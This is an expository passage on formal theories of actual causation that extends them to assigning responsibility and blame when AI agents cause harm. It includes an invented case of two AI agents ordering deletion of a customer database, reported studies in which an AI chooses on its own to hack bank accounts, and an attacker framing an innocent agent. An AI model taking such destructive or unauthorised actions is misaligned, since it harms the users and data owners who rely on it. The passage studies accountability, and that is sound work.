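Halpern calls the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice. A child may first think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Verdicts ought to change as people learn such things. But he argues that few undiscovered features are likely to matter except in very unusual circumstances, since otherwise we would probably have noticed them.

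### When verdicts are stable

The construction relies on situations in which X₁ is 0 although its equation makes it 1, but Halpern's stability result excludes them. As in the 2010 essay, a witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern assumes that a world fails this standard if a new variable departs from its equation, and that adding variables doesn't change how the actual world compares with worlds produced by setting old variables. Under these assumptions, if X = x is not a cause in M, it is not a cause in any conservative extension of M.

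To prove this, suppose the larger model had a witness for X = x. If the new variables have the values their equations give, setting them changes nothing, and the old variables alone would provide a witness in M. If a new variable has some other value, the world is too abnormal to count. So under these assumptions, added detail can remove a single-variable cause but can't create one.

A conjunction of several variables' values can still change from non-cause to cause and back, but only once. In Halpern's example, two scanners, B and C, record a vote A, and D = B ∧ C. The candidate wins if A, B or D is 1, and all three are. B = 1 is a cause of the win by itself, so the pair B = 1 and C = 1 is not minimal and therefore not a cause. Adding D′ = B ∧ ¬A, which works like BH in the rock throw, stops B = 1 from being a cause by itself, and the pair becomes a cause. Adding D″ = D ∧ ¬A then stops the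 pair from being a cause too. Halpern proves that the reverse sequence, from cause to non-cause to cause, is impossible under his assumptions.

Halpern concedes that the main assumption is strong. The normality ordering ranks worlds without regard to context, so calling every departure from a new variable's equation abnormal implies that the variable's actual value was normal. He thinks this is often reasonable, because people tend not to mention variables that have their expected values.

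The assumption fails in the forest fire example. Suppose the match and the fire are the only endogenous variables in the model, and the lightning is left in the background. Lightning does strike, so the forest burns with or without the match, and the match is not a cause. Making the lightning an endogenous variable is a conservative extension, but the match then becomes a cause. Its witness is a world with neither lightning nor match, which is normal even though it departs from the equation for lightning in this context. Accident investigators often add a variable because something unusual happened, and the theorem does not rule out a reversal in those cases.

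### The modified definition and the rock throw

The stability assumption causes a different problem under the modified definition. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's throw is only part of a cause until a conservative extension adds SH and BH, which makes it a cause by itself. The witness sets ST to 0 and holds BH at 0, but the equation for BH gives 1 because Billy still throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. Since BH is a new variable, the stability assumption excludes this witness for violating its equation.

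Suzy's throw alone has no other witness, but the pair of throws does, because a world in which nobody throws breaks neither of the new equations. If that world is normal enough, the pair becomes the cause again, and Billy's throw is again part of it. The assumption therefore keeps the verdict stable by cancelling the result that Halpern and Pearl added SH and BH to obtain. The same happens with Spohn's switch, where S = 1 becomes a cause by itself only when one holds D at 0 against its equation.

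This is a calculation from the definitions, and it doesn't contradict the theorem. The updated definition avoids the difficulty because its witness for Suzy's throw sets BT to 0 and leaves SH and BH to follow their equations. A modeler who prefers the modified definition must either allow the witness that holds BH at 0 and give up this guarantee of stability, or exclude it and lose the standard verdict about Suzy. Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) also has a section on the stability of causality and non-causality.

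### Fault trees

Engineers analyse failures with fault trees, diagrams that combine component failures through AND and OR gates. They normally treat two trees as equivalent if the same combinations of component failures make the system fail in both. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, show that equivalent trees can yield different verdicts about actual causation.

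Their example is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online bell when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to raise the alarm. Suppose that the electricity and the public fail but the operator doesn't. Under the 2001 definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock's failure to open if the model has no variable for the combined alert. It is no longer a cause once the model includes AF, which is 1 if both the public and the operator fail. The case has the same structure as the prisoner and the two guns, and under the updated definition the public's failure is not a cause with or without AF.

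The updated definition can still give different verdicts on equivalent trees. Caltais and colleagues describe a pair in which a component that never makes a difference to the system counts as a cause in one tree but not in the other. In the tree where it is not a cause, an AND gate and an OR gate share an input. Only 10 of the 54 real-world trees in one benchmark have a path with that arrangement.

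Under the modified definition, verdicts about component failures depend only on which combinations of failures bring down the system, so redrawing the gates can't change them. This guarantee is stronger than Halpern's and needs no assumption about normality, but it applies only to trees without NOT gates. The rock throw, a case of preemption in which added detail changed the verdict about Suzy, needs a NOT gate because Billy's rock hits the bottle only if Suzy's does not.

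### Choosing a language instead of a model

Halpern and the computer scientist Rafael Pass later defined causation without structural equations. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some other true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false. A must also be minimal. C must come from a set of permitted statements, and the verdict is relative to that set.

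If C is limited to statements that certain variables have their actual values, the definition agrees with the modified HP definition in causal models. Allowing C to contain "or" changes the results. In the rock throw, it is true that Suzy's rock doesn't hit the bottle or Billy's doesn't, since Billy's doesn't. If Billy hadn't thrown, that statement could still be true with neither rock hitting, and the bottle would survive. Billy's throw is then a cause on Halpern and Pass's way of evaluating such statements in causal models.

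If statements can be joined with "or" without restriction, everything true becomes a cause of everything else true. Suppose Alice sneezed and the bottle shattered. Then it is true that Alice sneezed or the bottle didn't shatter. If she hadn't sneezed and that statement were still true, the bottle would not have shattered, so her sneeze counts as a cause of the shattering.

A ban on "or" is not obviously right either. Halpern and Pass describe Bob, who runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code. The HP definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, because he could have stayed and entered the right code. When Halpern and Pass apply their definition to possible worlds and ban "or", the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. That seems better for a 100-digit code, but the HP verdict seems better if the code has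 one digit and Bob gets several attempts. They suggest that normality, or a limit on the use of "or", might help.

The choice of variables therefore becomes a choice of language. The permitted statements are about variables, so someone still has to decide whether to include a variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle, and how statements about the variables may be combined. In possible-worlds models, the verdict also depends on which alternatives are closest to what happened. If the closest alternative to the actual rock throw is one in which neither child throws, Billy's throw passes even the but-for test. One could at least adopt a single rule about permitted statements for all cases, whereas a modeler chooses variables case by case. But Bob's two codes suggest that no simple rule of this kind will always give the verdict people expect.

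## Blaming AI systems when the verdict depends on the model

Neither the 2010 essay nor the 2016 paper discusses blame for AI systems, but their argument extends to it fairly directly. Formal accounts of blame usually start from a verdict about causation, so if that verdict changes with the model, the blame can change too.

### From cause to blame

Under the HP definitions, an event either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1) for a cause and 0 for anything else, where k is the smallest number of facts that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6. Because the degrees are not shares, they need not add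 up to 1.

Degrees of responsibility depend on the model. In the three-variable model of the rock throw, Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2. When the model also includes whose rock hits, Billy's degree falls to 0 and Suzy's rises to 1, because holding Billy's miss at its actual value does not change any variable. Chockler and Halpern add that if one refuses to consider a world where Billy's accurate throw misses, Suzy's degree is 1/2 again.

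Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on the agent's beliefs. It is the agent's degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the agent thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows who. The one with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, yet each has degree of blame 1/10. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing about its fatal side effect, the doctor's blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs but high by the beliefs the doctor should have had after reading the literature. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer would have to persuade the court to use one set of beliefs or the other.

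Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure something different. They compare the action taken, a, with each alternative a′:

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′))

They multiply δ by (N − extra cost of a′)/N and take the highest result over all the alternatives. The modeler chooses N to set how much cost matters. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, the cost can reduce Bob's blameworthiness almost to 0. The probabilities need not be the agent's own, since a drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely. Under their definition of intention, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. For an AI agent, someone has to supply the probabilities and the preferences.

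In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) wants a definition of moral responsibility that people can apply to AI systems and that the systems can use when making decisions. The definition requires that the action caused the outcome and that the agent was aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences. Beckers assumes only minimal agency so that the definition can cover current systems, but someone still has to decide what an AI system was aware of.

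### A deleted database

In an invented case, two AI agents, A and B, each order the deletion of the same customer database. A's order runs first, and the data are lost (L = 1). Under the modified definition, an agent's grade is 1/(size of the cause + number of variables frozen at their actual values), using whichever cause and witness give the highest grade.

| Equations | A's order | B's order | Failure to halt |
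|---|---|---|---|
| L = A ∨ B | 1/2 | 1/2 | not in the model |
| EA = A; EB = B ∧ ¬EA; L = EA ∨ EB | 1/2 | 0 | not in the model |
| EA and EB as above; L = (EA ∨ EB) ∧ ¬H | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first model, the data survive only if neither agent gives the order. The two orders together are the cause, and no other variables need to be held at their actual values to show this, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(2 + 0), or 1/2.

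The second model adds EA and EB, which record whose order deletes the data. This is preemption, with A in Suzy's place. With EB held at 0, removing A's order saves the data, so A's order is a cause by itself, with grade 1/(1 + 1). B did the same thing as A, but its order is no longer part of any cause, only because it ran later.

The third model adds a variable H for a supervisor that could have halted the deletion but didn't, so H = 0. Setting H to 1 saves the data without freezing any other variable, so the failure to halt gets a grade of 1, twice A's. Adding H doesn't change the grades of A or B, but A's vendor can now blame the supervisor.

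Under the equations alone, everyone with access to a stop button would also get a grade of 1. Treating a duty to halt as a norm, in the sense of the 2010 essay, narrows this group. If the supervisor's job is to review destructive orders, a world where it halts the deletion is at least as normal as what happened, and its failure to do so counts as a cause. If it is only a monitoring tool that nobody expects to intervene, a world where it halts the deletion may be less normal than what happened. Every witness for the omission includes a halt, so the normality ranking would then exclude them all, and the grade would drop from 1 to 0 with the equations unchanged.

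The same ranking also has to allow the witness against A, a world where B's order arrives at an intact database and does nothing. If that world is too abnormal, the pair of orders becomes the cause again and B's grade returns to 1/2.

Blameworthiness in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense depends on what the agents expected, not on whether the model includes EA and EB. It uses only what would happen if an agent acted differently, and these two variables don't affect that. If neither agent expected the other's order, and each was sure that its own would delete the data, both are blameworthy to degree 1, ignoring costs. But if each was certain that the other would order the deletion anyway, both are blameworthy to degree 0, even though the data were deleted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest judging the group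 as a single agent and then dividing its blame, but leave the details to further research.

A model can also make it impossible to name the AI as a cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) explains crashes of a simulated self-driving car. Its model has a variable for whether each obstacle is present, and the car's neural controller is part of the equations, so an explanation is a set of obstacles. That is useful to an engineer looking for situations the car can't handle, but less useful to an injured person who thinks the controller was badly trained.

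### Grading agents automatically

In August 2026, the Duke University engineers Du and Chen presented *Audita*, a system that grades agents with the modified definition and the formula used for the database. Each agent must sign its messages, cite the earlier messages it acted on and state the effect it intends. A sealed record makes later tampering detectable.

After an accident, Audita first drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then grades the remaining commands and reruns the system without each supposed cause to check that removing it would have prevented the harm. An agent is culpable only if its grade is above 0 and it breached a duty.

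Du and Chen say that their formula recovers Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but in the database case it doesn't. Chockler and Halpern count only facts that have to change, so by their definition A's degree in the second model would be 1 rather than 1/2.

The first step settles one of the disputes about the database. B's order did not delete anything, so Audita would drop it even if no lawyer proposed EA and EB. Du and Chen tested pairs of simulated accidents with identical transcripts, in which the second command took effect in only one of the two. Methods that read only the transcript have to give both accidents the same verdict, but Audita told them apart every time.

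The verdict still depends on other choices. The operator declares which outcome to investigate. If the outcome is "the database was deleted", a missing backup is irrelevant, but if it is "the data cannot be recovered", the missing backup may be a cause. The variables are recorded messages, each either present or absent. An omission gets a variable only if someone has registered a duty to act, so without a registered duty to halt, the supervisor's failure to do so can't be graded. Audita also assumes that agents influence each other only through the record, which would leave out an employee's spoken instruction to A.

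Du and Chen measured the difference between the reported grades and the correct ones. In one test, language models worked together on school mathematics problems, some with injected faults. Audita, without access to the correct answers, had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the strongest rival method and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Removing Audita's duty rules raised its error to 0.408.

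A second test used simulated accidents with structures based on 42 public reports of robot accidents. Audita's error was 0 on all five main types. In 300 further accidents with no culprit, it assigned no blame, whereas the language-model judges always named someone, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

The correct grades in these tests combine Chockler–Halpern degrees with duties. The low errors are good evidence that Audita applies this standard accurately, but they can't show that the standard is right. A judge that must name a single culprit will also do badly when the correct answer splits the blame equally between two.

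Du and Chen state several limits:

- The checks are exact only if one can rerun the system exactly. On an outside benchmark of 184 logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges.
- Computing time doubles with each added candidate cause, and exact grading within one second stops at about eight.
- When the experimenters moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it didn't shift any of it to innocent agents.
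- Harms that build up without a definite moment of failure are out of scope, and there have been no tests on physical robots.

They also prove that causation alone can mislead. An attacker can adopt a policy of causing harm only if an innocent agent sends a certain message, which makes that message a but-for cause. In 600 simulated incidents, attackers always succeeded in raising an innocent agent's grade to 1. Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because it had breached no duty. But they prove that, where honest errors are possible, no standard of this kind can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

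Du and Chen's claim that Audita turns blame "from an argument about logs into a calculation over evidence" is fair for questions such as who sent an order and whether it took effect. But findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases when they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty. People would still have to argue about that standard, preferably before an accident. Du and Chen accept that a verdict must state its standard, and they offer Audita's verdicts as an input to legal judgment.

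### How people rate the causes

Studies of people's judgments are evidence about what juries and the public are likely to accept, but they don't test the HP definition, which doesn't predict ratings on a scale.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI both played a part in hacking bank accounts, then rated everyone involved from 0 to 100. In Study 1, which had 50 participants, the user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose hacking by itself. The mean causality rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user.

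Study 2 varied the user's instructions. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 82.0 and the AI 62.2. When the AI chose the method, they rated the AI 79.5 and the user 50.9. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made little difference. Study 3 swapped the roles. Participants rated a human who hacked the bank on an AI's explicit orders about 84 and the AI 56, so they rated the human higher whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

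Study 4 added the developer. In the story with an explicit order, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other story, the developer had not done enough safety testing, and the user went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Study 5 left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and an agentic tool, which carried them out. About 80 people read each story. The last column shows how likely participants thought the loss would have been without each party.

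| Study and story | Party | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, user orders hacking | User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 | 58.8 |
| | AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 23.8 |
| | Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 28.7 |
| 4, AI chooses hacking | User | 38.1 | 36.4 | 25.1 | 57.4 |
| | AI | 73.3 | 68.5 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| | Developer | 81.8 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 27.5 |
| 5, user orders hacking | User | 88.7 | 92.9 | 82.1 | 20.2 |
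| | Language model | 51.8 | 48.1 | 50.1 | 21.2 |
| | Agentic tool | 56.7 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 18.8 |
| 5, AI chooses hacking | User | 25.0 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 31.4 |
| | Language model | 68.7 | 69.9 | 57.3 | 24.1 |
| | Agentic tool | 78.4 | 79.3 | 63.5 | 20.7 |

In Study 4, participants gave the user who ordered the hacking the highest causality rating, although they thought the loss fairly likely even without that user, so they did not simply apply the but-for test. The developer's causality rating did not differ significantly from the user's in the first story or the AI's in the second.

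Mentioning more parties seems to have lowered the user's causality rating. When the AI chose to hack, that rating was 50.9 in Study 2, 38.1 with the developer in the story and 25.0 with the AI split in two. The ratings come from separate groups that read somewhat different stories, and the drop with the developer is only just significant (p = .040). Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI lowered its own rating from 79.5 to 68.7. They describe 68.7 as the average of the two parts, but it is the language model's rating alone, and the average would be about 73.5.

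HP grades don't behave like this. In a simple chain, where the loss requires the user's request, the plan and the tool's action, each is a but-for cause with grade 1, and splitting the AI doesn't lower the user's grade. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, give a similar example in which a car has a distracted driver, and its obstacle detector and driving assistant are each a but-for cause of avoiding a collision. Participants seem to have treated causality more like a fixed total to be divided, although nobody told them to make their ratings add up to one.

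### When the AI cannot be at fault

American juries often have to divide fault into percentages, but an AI system can't be assigned a share because it is not a legal person. In an experiment released in November, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how 199 American mock jurors redistribute the fault they would have assigned to the AI. Each participant judged two accidents from a set of four, which included one where an AI deleted a business's files. They first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

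Of the 190 participants whose two answers both passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three people who divided the fault for a leaked manuscript identically, with 15% for the AI, did different things with that 15%:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First person's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
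| Second person's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third person's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's fault went to the victim or the user. All of these answers misplaced fault if the deployer should absorb all of it, as an employer does for an employee. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, as in the second revision, only 27% misplaced fault, by giving the victim or the user more than a proportional share. The size of the problem therefore depends on one's view of who should answer for an AI.

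In a final round, the researchers explained the legal rules for compensation. Under some rules, a small change in the percentages of fault can decide whether the victim gets anything. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who learned rules without one. One juror raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make the deployer liable for all the damages. The juror justified this by assuming that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case description neither stated nor implied.
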